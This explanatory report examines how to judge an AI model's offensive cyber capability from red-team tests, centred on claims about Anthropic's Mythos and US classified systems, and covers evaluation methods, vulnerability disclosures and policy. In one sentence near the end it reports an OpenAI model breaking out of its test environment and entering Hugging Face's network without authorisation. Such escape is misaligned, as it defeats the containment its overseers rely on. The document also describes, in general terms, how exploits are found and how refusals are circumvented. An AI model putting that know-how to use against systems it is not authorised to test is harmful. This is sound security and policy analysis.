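# How to judge a model's offensive cyber potential from red-team results

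## What red-team tests are, and what happened when Mythos was tried on classified systems

A red-team test is an authorised attack on a computer system, made to learn how a hostile attacker could get in. Armed forces, banks and software companies used skilled people to run such tests long before AI was involved. AI models have since become good enough at finding software weaknesses to take over some of that work. When a model's attack succeeds, the result shows the system's operator what to repair and is also evidence of what the model could do in hostile hands.

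Red-team tests came to wide notice through Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic has kept from general release because of its skill at hacking. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret US networks, and Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. Twelve days later an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more modest account (Finley 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a testing exercise, but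 that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

### The accounts of Warner, Rudd and the unnamed officials

Warner's remark was brief, the hearing was not about security, and nobody there was well placed to check what he said. The Senate Banking Committee's notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology industry association and three from policy institutes. None came from the NSA, Cyber Command or Anthropic.

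Warner made the remark while arguing for a law, which gave him a reason to choose the most vivid version of what he had heard. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the remark, in which he says "thank God it was Anthropic" and warns against relying on voluntary testing by a company with a less ethical chief executive. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also reports that he cited the episode in support of mandatory evaluation before release.

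The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June, and within days social-media users were describing it as a confirmed breach of the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the claim's spread and quoted Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article. Joshi thought it "a mistake to read that literally" and regretted printing the line without caveats. He wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions, though this was his own judgement and he named no source for it.

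Joshi later posted an update, which a commenter on the forum Hacker News copied. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said Rudd did use the words "hours, not weeks", but was talking about a red-teaming effort to test the security of internal networks.

| Who spoke | How directly they knew | What they claimed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, at the hearing of 11 June | At second hand, from Rudd | Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" in hours | Which systems, under what conditions, and what "broke into" meant |
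| Unnamed US official, to the Associated Press on 23 June (Finley) | Not stated | Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours, in highly sensitive systems, during a test | Whether anyone exploited them, then or later, and how many systems had them |
| Unnamed US official, to Joshi after 14 June (Hacker News) | Not stated | Warner misunderstood Rudd, who did say "hours, not weeks" about red-teaming internal networks | What exactly Warner got wrong |

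All three accounts agree on speed, the best-supported part of the story. But nobody has said what would have taken weeks. The natural guess is a human team doing the same job.

"Broke into" and "almost all" have much weaker support. Both phrases come from Warner alone, and a later official says he misunderstood. Rudd may also have simplified the findings before Warner did. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) points out that Rudd made his career in special operations and had led the NSA only since March, so he was probably summarising a technical briefing by other people. Still, the Associated Press's official did not contradict Warner outright. The official said that finding a vulnerability within hours does not mean exploiting it within hours, which would be true whether Mythos had exploited nothing or had exploited everything by the next morning. Officials also have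 a motive to play down what Mythos did, since they are supposed to protect these systems.

### The basic terms, through one example

Much of the difference between these accounts lies in a few technical words. Suppose a hospital lets patients log in to a website to read their test results. The address of each results page ends in a number, such as 4017 for one patient and 4018 for the next. The site checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the page they request belongs to them.

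That missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a weakness in software or its configuration that could let someone do something they are not permitted to do. A vulnerability can exist for years without harming anyone.

An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. For the hospital site, it could be a ten-line script that logs in under an ordinary account, requests every number from 1 to 50,000 and saves the responses. That script would take a few minutes to write. For other flaws, developing an exploit can take weeks or prove impossible, because another defence blocks the attack or because the flaw only lets an attacker crash a program, not control it. Someone who reports the missing check to the hospital has found a vulnerability but has not yet read anyone's results. The Associated Press's account confirms only that Mythos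 found vulnerabilities within those hours, not that it exploited them.

Suppose the hospital bought the website from a software company that doesn't know the check is missing. The flaw is then a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch (a software update that removes a vulnerability) exists yet. Once somebody tells the company, it can write and release a patch that adds the check, but the hospital stays exposed until its staff install it. An old, well-known flaw can therefore be as useful to an attacker as a zero-day if the owner is slow to update.

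None of the public accounts of the Mythos test makes clear whether the flaws the model found were already known or new. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News claimed that secret networks rely mainly on being cut off from the internet for security and otherwise run ordinary commercial software, much of it dated. If that was true of the tested systems, many of the findings could have been flaws that already had patches. But the claim is unverified, and the opposite may be true.

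A hospital that wants to know how safe its records are can hire a red team to try to break into them, with written permission and agreed limits. Popular Mechanics' *Inside NSA Red Team Secret Ops With Government's Top Hackers* compares such teams to special forces and says that clients pay them to break into the clients' own networks so that the flaws get patched before a malicious attacker finds them. The NSA has a red team that attacks the networks of the rest of the Defense Department as a service.

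Researchers who want to measure the attacker's skill usually build an artificial target instead. The simplest is a capture-the-flag task, a short, self-contained hacking puzzle. Researchers might copy the results site onto a separate machine, add a page for an invented patient and hide a string of characters there. A person or a model solves the task by retrieving the string. A computer can check the answer, so researchers can run the same puzzle hundreds of times.

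A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out an attack with many steps. In a hospital range, the attacker might enter through the website, find a staff password on the server behind it, use the password to log in to a pharmacy computer, and from there reach the main patient database. A model that solves single puzzles quickly can still get stuck partway through such an attack.

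### What is not public about the test

Few of the details that would settle the matter are public. The NSA and an Anthropic spokesman both declined to comment to the Associated Press. The CyberSec Guru reviewed the record on 21 June and found no incident report, technical bulletin or vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's long public statement about the June directive against its models did not mention classified systems. Warner introduced six AI bills on 21 July. In the prepared text of his speech, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), he calls for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and says that such models can help identify cyber vulnerabilities, but he leaves out the claim about classified systems. He may have accepted the correction, or he may not have had room for the claim in a speech that also covered data centres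 and job losses.

It is uncertain which version of the model was tested. Warner said only "Mythos", a name that covers more than one release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and twelve days later Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed a report that the NSA was already using it. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* names the newer Mythos 5 as the version in the test, which Warner did not specify. The NSA had Mythos 5 at some point in June, since DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the agency had partially lost access to it. But Fable 5, the limited version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offered to the public, came out only two days before Warner spoke. Unless the NSA received Mythos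 5 well before that launch, the timing suggests that the test used Mythos Preview.

It is also unclear whether the model attacked live systems or copies. Virtual Uncle describes replica environments that mirrored the classified networks, but offers this as "the credible reading" and cites no one who was there. The Next Web writes that the agencies ran Mythos against their own classified environments, and the official who spoke to Joshi referred to internal networks. Those phrases suggest real systems but don't rule out copies. A copy may lack the original's monitoring, daily traffic and unusual local settings, while testers on a live system usually avoid anything that might interrupt work.

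What the agencies gave the model at the start matters as much. A model with the hospital site's source code could find the missing check by reading, while one that saw only the login page would have to find it by trial and error. Nobody has said whether Mythos received source code, passwords or network diagrams. It very probably had some network access, because the US government keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet and somebody had to bring the model to them. One Hacker News commenter summed up Joshi's update by saying that human testers who were already inside the secret network worked faster with Mythos. Another commenter objected and posted the text, which doesn't mention prior access or how the testers divided the work. The summary may well be a good guess, but it has no source.

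It is still unclear how much people helped Mythos. At one extreme, it could have run by itself and produced a list of results. At the other, experienced NSA staff could have picked the targets, discarded the false alarms, supplied the agency's own attack tools and asked the model for help when they got stuck. A general could say "Mythos did it in hours" in either case, but the two cases imply very different things about the model.

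"Almost all" is also unclear without a total, and accounts differ on which systems to count. Warner spoke of "our classified systems", which could mean those of the whole government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* narrowed the claim to systems that belong to the NSA. VPNCentral narrowed it further to systems that the NSA and Cyber Command tested. The number tested could be ten or several hundred. If it was ten and the model found something in nine, the claim would be true on VPNCentral's reading but wildly misleading on Warner's.

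Finally, no account mentions defenders. A classified network normally has people and software watching for intruders, and a red-team test may include these defenses or leave them out. If they were left out, the test could not show whether anyone would have noticed Mythos's activity.

### Testing a system and testing a model

Red teams embarrassed the US government long before AI models could do such work. In the summer of 1997 Kenneth Minihan, then director of the NSA, launched a classified war game called Eligible Receiver because he thought that only a shock would move officials who were neglecting the security of their networks. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, NSA staff played Iranian, North Korean and Cuban attackers in the first phase, which took place on paper. Defenders from the CIA, the FBI, the State Department and other agencies failed to prevent major simulated damage to systems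 such as emergency call centres. Minihan wanted to expose the state of the defences rather than test his own staff, whom he already knew to be good at their jobs.

That was a test of systems, meant to find out whether these networks were secure. An owner who wants to know that benefits from helping the attackers. The hospital should give its red team the source code and a staff account, and let it use any tool it likes, because each shortcut helps the team find more flaws per day of work. The repair is the same whether a person, an old scanning program or an AI model found the missing check.

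A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whatever system the testers try it on. Here the same shortcuts distort the result. If an engineer pointed the model at the right file, the engineer deserves part of the credit for its success. The testers have to record what the model received, how many attempts it had and where a person stepped in. They also need to know how hard the target was, which they can learn by having other attackers try it. Artificial targets make this easier, and they also make failure informative, because the researchers planted the flaw and know it is there. If the model finds nothing on the hospital's real site, they cannot tell whether the model is weak or the site is secure.

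Most of the public evidence suggests that the agencies set up the Mythos exercise to test their own systems. The official cited by the Associated Press said that it took place under Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to secure important software. The official who corrected Warner said it was meant to test the security of internal networks. According to The CyberSec Guru's summary of an April report by the news site Axios, the NSA was using Mythos Preview mainly to scan its own environments for exploitable vulnerabilities. The government's formal process for measuring models barely existed at the time, since President Trump had ordered agencies to build one only on 2 June and had given them sixty days. The agencies may also have wanted to learn how good Mythos was, as would be natural when trying a new tool on their own networks.

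Warner and much of the press nevertheless presented the outcome as a finding about Mythos. Warner used it to argue for testing models. Tom's Hardware reported that Rudd had briefed Warner on the model's capability, and offered the story as an explanation for the government's sudden ban on Anthropic's models. Someone interested only in the networks could have said instead that the NSA had found flaws in almost all of its classified systems that a fast enough search would turn up.

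Officials have tended to treat the danger of a model and the weakness of its potential targets as one question, and in practice the two are related. Discussing the June directive, one official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the newest Anthropic model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus. On that view, the model's danger depends on the condition of the systems it might attack and would shrink as they were repaired.

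The NSA has since taken on work that clearly concerns AI models. In August, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Earlier that month, Senator Mark Warner and four other senators complained that the government's standards for evaluating a model's national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

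Testers can answer both questions with a single exercise if they record what the model received, what people did for it, and how at least one other attacker did on the same systems. It is also not public whether the agencies kept such records for Mythos.

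## The case that these tests reveal dangerous offensive capability

Warner, Anthropic and some policy researchers treat red-team results mainly as evidence about the model. They think a model that can break into a system for its owner could do the same for a criminal or a hostile state.

The argument is that someone testing a hospital's website with permission takes the same steps as a thief, including writing a script to collect other patients' results. The tester's contract makes the work legal and determines who gets the results, but the script would run without it. A model that can write that script therefore has the skill to steal those results, whatever its user intends.

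People seldom worry about this with human testers, because the skill stays with the tester and a hospital can hire someone it trusts. A model's skill is available to anyone who can use the model. Companies rely on safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits) to limit this. But users sometimes find ways round a refusal, spies could steal the model's parameters (the numbers that make it work), and other developers may build equally capable models without effective safeguards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by only four to seven months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't stop a user from training it not to refuse.

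Goldstein concludes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that efforts to contain such abilities will probably fail. One of his reasons is that Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code in March, but this is weak evidence because code without a model's parameters is not a working model. His better reason is that leading companies usually reproduce each other's advances within months.

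The comparison between tester and thief assumes that both start with the same access. A hospital may give its red team source code that a thief wouldn't have. But anyone can read open-source code, and most of the detailed evidence Anthropic has published concerns open-source software.

### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) says that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic's staff put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They ran many copies at once,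 each on a different file, and had a final copy filter out trivial findings.

The oldest flaw found in these tests was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of gaps, which are the ranges the other computer has not yet confirmed receiving. The code checked the end of each confirmed range but not the start. An attacker could send a starting point so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat it as both before the gap and beyond everything confirmed so far. The system would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. The bug lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

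Mythos Preview's exploit of a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system is better evidence of danger. The model found the flaw and wrote an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody helped the model after the initial request.

The model also wrote a web browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and got through two layers of isolation. Browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to take control of it. Elsewhere in the post, Carlini and colleagues describe working with the model to make its browser exploits more severe, so people may have contributed to this one.

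The most troubling claim for anyone worried about unskilled attackers is that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight to find flaws that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. These engineers aren't typical amateurs, since they can program and know how to direct a model, but specialists used to need years of practice to do this.

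| Anthropic's claim in April 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Thousands of zero-days | Very little in April, when over 99% had no patch and Anthropic withheld the details; considerably more since |
| The OpenBSD bug | The bug itself, which now has a patch |
| The FreeBSD exploit | The flaw, which has a public record (CVE-2026-4747), but not whether the model worked alone |
| The four-flaw browser exploit | In April, only hashes of browser exploits |
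| Overnight exploits by untrained engineers | Nothing, since Anthropic named neither the software nor the number of failed attempts |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and finding a different file that produces the same string is practically impossible. If Anthropic later releases a report that matches a hash from April, readers will know that Anthropic had the report in April. Until then, readers can't learn anything about the contents from the hash, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the file could be empty.

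The claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws has held up fairly well. Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws by 2 November and judged 6,009 of them real, though Anthropic engaged the firms and the count includes flaws found by its other models. The severity of the flaws is more doubtful. In Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, from May, reviewers agreed with only 62.4% of Mythos Preview's high or critical severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

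Outsiders can confirm many of the flaws, but they mostly have to take Anthropic's word for how the model found them. A bug report looks the same whether the model worked alone or an expert steered it for a week, and the argument about unskilled attackers depends on which of these happened. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the company's refusal to release details "a big problem".

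### The argument from speed

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. The experts were estimating, since nobody timed them on the same job. If their estimate is roughly right, attackers gain most against flaws that already have a patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch helps attackers find the flaw by showing them what the maker changed. Attackers then have until users install the patch to write and use an exploit.

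Suppose a software company releases a patch. One hospital installs it after a week and another after a month. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, the quicker hospital is safe and the slower one is exposed for about 16 days. If attackers need one day, the quicker hospital is exposed for 6 days and the slower one for about 29. Faster exploits therefore matter most to organisations that patch promptly, because prompt patching used to be enough to protect them.

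Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

Repair is much slower. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial control systems applied patches at least monthly. Software makers are also slow to produce patches. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them.

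IAPS, a think tank, also reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These numbers probably overstate the change. They cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and if the average groups flaws by date of disclosure, it could not yet include a two-year delay for a flaw disclosed in 2026. Most of the fall also came before Mythos existed. But the argument holds even if the figures are inexact, as long as attackers can write exploits faster than most organisations patch, which seems likely.

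### The argument from trend

Even if today's models are not dangerous enough to worry about, later models might be. The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, used as a proxy for difficulty.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the institute measures it. Its researchers collected self-contained hacking tasks and gave each one a human completion time. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the tasks and worked out how its success rate changed with length. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes fitting a statistical curve to such results, following a method developed by the research organisation METR.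 A simple curve of this kind is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. AISI reports the 80% horizon, which it put at 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

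In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests could not show where it would begin to fail.

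Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on general software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months since 2024 by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals. All of these groups measure difficulty by human time, so their agreement can't show that human time is a good measure. AISI notes that models fail at some tasks people do quickly and succeed easily at others people find hard. It also says that its curve is not a forecast. The trend does support a warning about old results, because a model's failure on a task in January is weak evidence of what its successor will do in December.

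### Is a test result a floor?

People who hold this view often add that a test can only understate the danger. IAPS says evaluations of Mythos should be seen as a "capability floor". The argument is that if testers got a model to do something with one set of tools and one budget, an attacker with the same model can copy their set-up and do about as well, and may find a better one.

There is good evidence that better set-ups exist. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), because without the limit the best models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. In its simulated networks it allowed up to 100 million, and performance was probably still rising at that limit. IAPS reports that going from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and that smaller models from as early as late 2024 had completed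 other simulated networks with purpose-built tools. A newer version of the model can also help. A later snapshot of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that the snapshot AISI tested first did not.

The floor argument works when the attacker faces the same task under the same conditions, but not when the conditions are harder. A model that succeeded with the hospital site's source code might fail without it, even with more computing power. For example, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, starting from an ordinary account on a Linux machine, repeatedly gained complete control. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because other defences got in the way.

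Extra attempts can even make an attack less likely to succeed. On an isolated test machine, a failed attempt costs a few dollars, and the model can immediately see from a crash that it has found something. On a network that defenders are watching, each failure may set off an alarm, and the hundredth attempt may come after they have locked the attacker out. A model with a high success rate in an undefended test may therefore have a lower one against a defended target, and AISI says its results do not show how well these abilities would carry over.

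If NSA specialists steered Mythos through the classified systems, the result shows the minimum Mythos can do with their help, and few criminals could match their expertise.

### What follows for policy

Warner concludes that the government should test the most advanced models before their public release, whether or not their developers agree. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which he introduced in July, would require a developer to give the NSA access to such a model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release. Fines would start at $100,000 a day. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. That wording fits the floor argument because it covers what others might get a model to do as well as what the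 developer has seen.

Yet the bill is milder than the argument behind it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill would not require government approval for a release or force a developer to fix anything. A company could release a model on schedule even if the NSA found that the model broke into everything it tried. The bill would give operators of power grids, hospitals and similar services three weeks to test the model against their systems before attackers had it, which is a short time for organisations that patch four times a year. The law firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

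By July, Warner had a better example than the classified test. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), he told reporters that an OpenAI model had broken out of its environment during internal testing and got into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had authorised the attack or prepared the target for it.

Others draw conclusions about China. At the hearing where Warner spoke about Mythos, Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, called the model a warning of how powerful AI hacking may become and urged Congress to tighten export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. IAPS also wants to keep the controls, because computing power helps a country train better models and get more out of the ones it has. The controls could slow a rival state that wants to build its own Mythos or run one on a huge scale. They would do much less to stop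 small groups that get hold of a finished model, since the whole OpenBSD search cost less than $20,000.

In June the US government went further and applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls after 18 days. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives had objected in a letter, which Finley quotes. They agreed that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but said that other models were too and that the order took useful tools away from defenders.

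## The case that these tests are defensive exercises

Many of the experts who signed that letter use AI models in red-team tests every day, and they expect a good test to find flaws that the organisation paying for it can then repair. On this view, Warner was describing good news, because the agencies learned about weaknesses in their classified systems from a tool they controlled. The Next Web stresses that nobody had intruded from outside. Software companies have benefited too. Microsoft patched some 620 flaws in a single month, which Schneier calls a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

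Testers tend to have help, such as source code or a staff account, so an outsider with the same model might fail where the red team succeeded.

The number of flaws a model finds also depends on how many the system has. A list of 200 could come from a network with 250 flaws and a model that finds 80% of them, or from a neglected network with 2,000 flaws and a model that finds 10%. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that "we've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities" and that his industry leaves many of them unfixed. If the classified networks had many unfixed flaws, a much weaker model might have produced an alarming list.

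Neglect poorly explains the flaws a model finds in well-tested software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which much other software uses to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

People who defend this view often conflate three claims: that the tests had a defensive purpose, that the conditions favoured the model, and that other models can do the same. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and each has different implications for how dangerous Mythos is.

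### The purpose of Project Glasswing

The classified test was part of Project Glasswing, which is the best public guide to the test's purpose. Anthropic launched the programme in April 2026 with eleven partners, namely Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview.

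The partners could use the model to scan their own and open-source code, to test compiled programs without seeing the source, and to attack their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, partners were to share what they learned as far as they could.

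Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, had received the model only about a week earlier and still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

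In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, members now have the highest level, which allows authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. New applicants for that level must show they are entitled to test such systems, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Ordinary red teams can apply for the level below if they confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level.

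Anthropic described this work as defensive because it expected other companies to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted important software repaired first. In June it estimated that this would take them 6 to 12 months. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The defensive framing helps Anthropic commercially, since it can sell the model to large customers while withholding it from everyone else. But the argument for restricting access depends on the model being dangerous. A company that thought Mythos harmless would have little reason to vet its users, so Glasswing is poor evidence that the danger is small.

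A test's purpose is only indirect evidence of a model's ability. Testers looking for flaws to fix usually help the attacker, so a reader who knows only that a test was defensive should guess that the model had help. Once the testers publish the conditions, the purpose adds no further evidence, because a thief with the same access could take the same steps. The purpose does settle other questions, such as whether anyone broke the law or stole secrets. People who pointed out that the NSA had not suffered a breach were right about what happened, but their correction doesn't show that Mythos is less capable.

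### The conditions in two British exercises

Two British government bodies have published much more about their tests than the American agencies have. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which staff from nine government organisations used AI models to look for flaws in government code. The centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published its results in June 2026. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud.

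| | Government Cyber Coordination Centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Public code of nine government organisations | A staging copy of the research platform, separate from the one in daily use |
| Access supplied | Code that anyone can read | Private source code for one method; an ordinary researcher's account on a virtual machine as the attacker's starting point |
| Human checking | Experts reviewed anything important; one team checked every line of its results | Engineers checked reports against the code and the running system |
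| Outside the test | Closed-source code, which the centre plans to add later | The platform in daily use, its users and any real data |
| Spending on tokens | £13,000 | Under £1,000 |

The hackathons produced 407 findings. The worst would have let an attacker skip a login, read private data or run code on the services' machines. Departments fixed all the critical flaws, and the centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The tokens cost about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, which may well have cost more.

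The total includes some weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* says the government found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, which is more than the centre itself claims.

People did much of the work. One team passed each collection of code through six AI agents in a row, each challenging the one before, and then had a person verify the results. Another ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave their output to a model as leads. A third wrote five sets of reusable instructions, based on an audit of hundreds of services. The centre concluded that "the model matters less than how it's used", and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when people structure the task properly.

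An attacker needed no special access to exploit one of the critical flaws. It affected a major government digital service that kept its code on GitHub, a website where developers store code and propose changes to it. GitHub can run automated jobs on a proposed change, and it normally restricts jobs set off by strangers. One of the service's jobs started when somebody posted a comment, so the restriction didn't apply. The job copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step ran any code in that text. A stranger could therefore have posted a comment that made GitHub's machine reveal passwords and access tokens, and might then have used those to tamper with the service's code.

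The testers' access gave them no advantage here, because an outsider could have read the same code and posted the same comment. Their other advantages included help from specialists at AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and from colleagues who knew how the services worked.

In the simplest of AISI's three methods, a model read the platform's private source code and reported problems. This method produced the most findings rated high or critical, but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious than rated or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already guarded against some of the rest. The method was easy to start but took the most staff time, because only senior engineers could assess the reports.

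AISI also had a model work alone from an ordinary researcher's account and try to reach information that the researcher shouldn't see. In the remaining method, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions and pursued the best leads by hand. Both methods uncovered a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An attacker could chain five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. One model found the chain for under £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

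The copy of the platform had the same detection software as the original. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of its cruder behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

Starting with a researcher's account gives an attacker a large advantage over an outsider, who would have to get into the platform first. Someone who has stolen a researcher's password has the same advantage, and so does a disloyal employee. AISI's result is good evidence of what a model can do for those people, but almost no evidence of what it can do for an attacker with no account. The test conditions therefore matter when judging capability, because they determine which task the model succeeded at.

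Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published the conditions of the classified test. People who give its result less weight because Mythos had help are making a reasonable guess, but they can't say how much less weight it deserves.

### The claim that other models can do the same

A group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* on 14 June 2026 to oppose the government's export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. SC Media soon counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former chief security officers. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* that the signers included people from Adobe and Nvidia, although the letter lists affiliations for reference only.

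The signers say Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. As evidence, they say that many of them regularly use other models for the same work and that, as they understood it, people could replicate the research behind the government's order on GPT-5.5, on Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models, and on Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. According to the letter itself, that research examined whether a model could tell that a piece of code was insecure after a person had pointed the model to it. This is much easier than searching a whole operating system for flaws or writing an exploit. The signers' daily experience is stronger evidence, but the letter contains no test results.

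Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", SC Media reports. The signers say that Mythos is not unique, and also that the government has taken the best capabilities away from defenders. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if Mythos is slightly better than its rivals. In that case, though, Mythos would give attackers only a small advantage, and defenders lose little without it.

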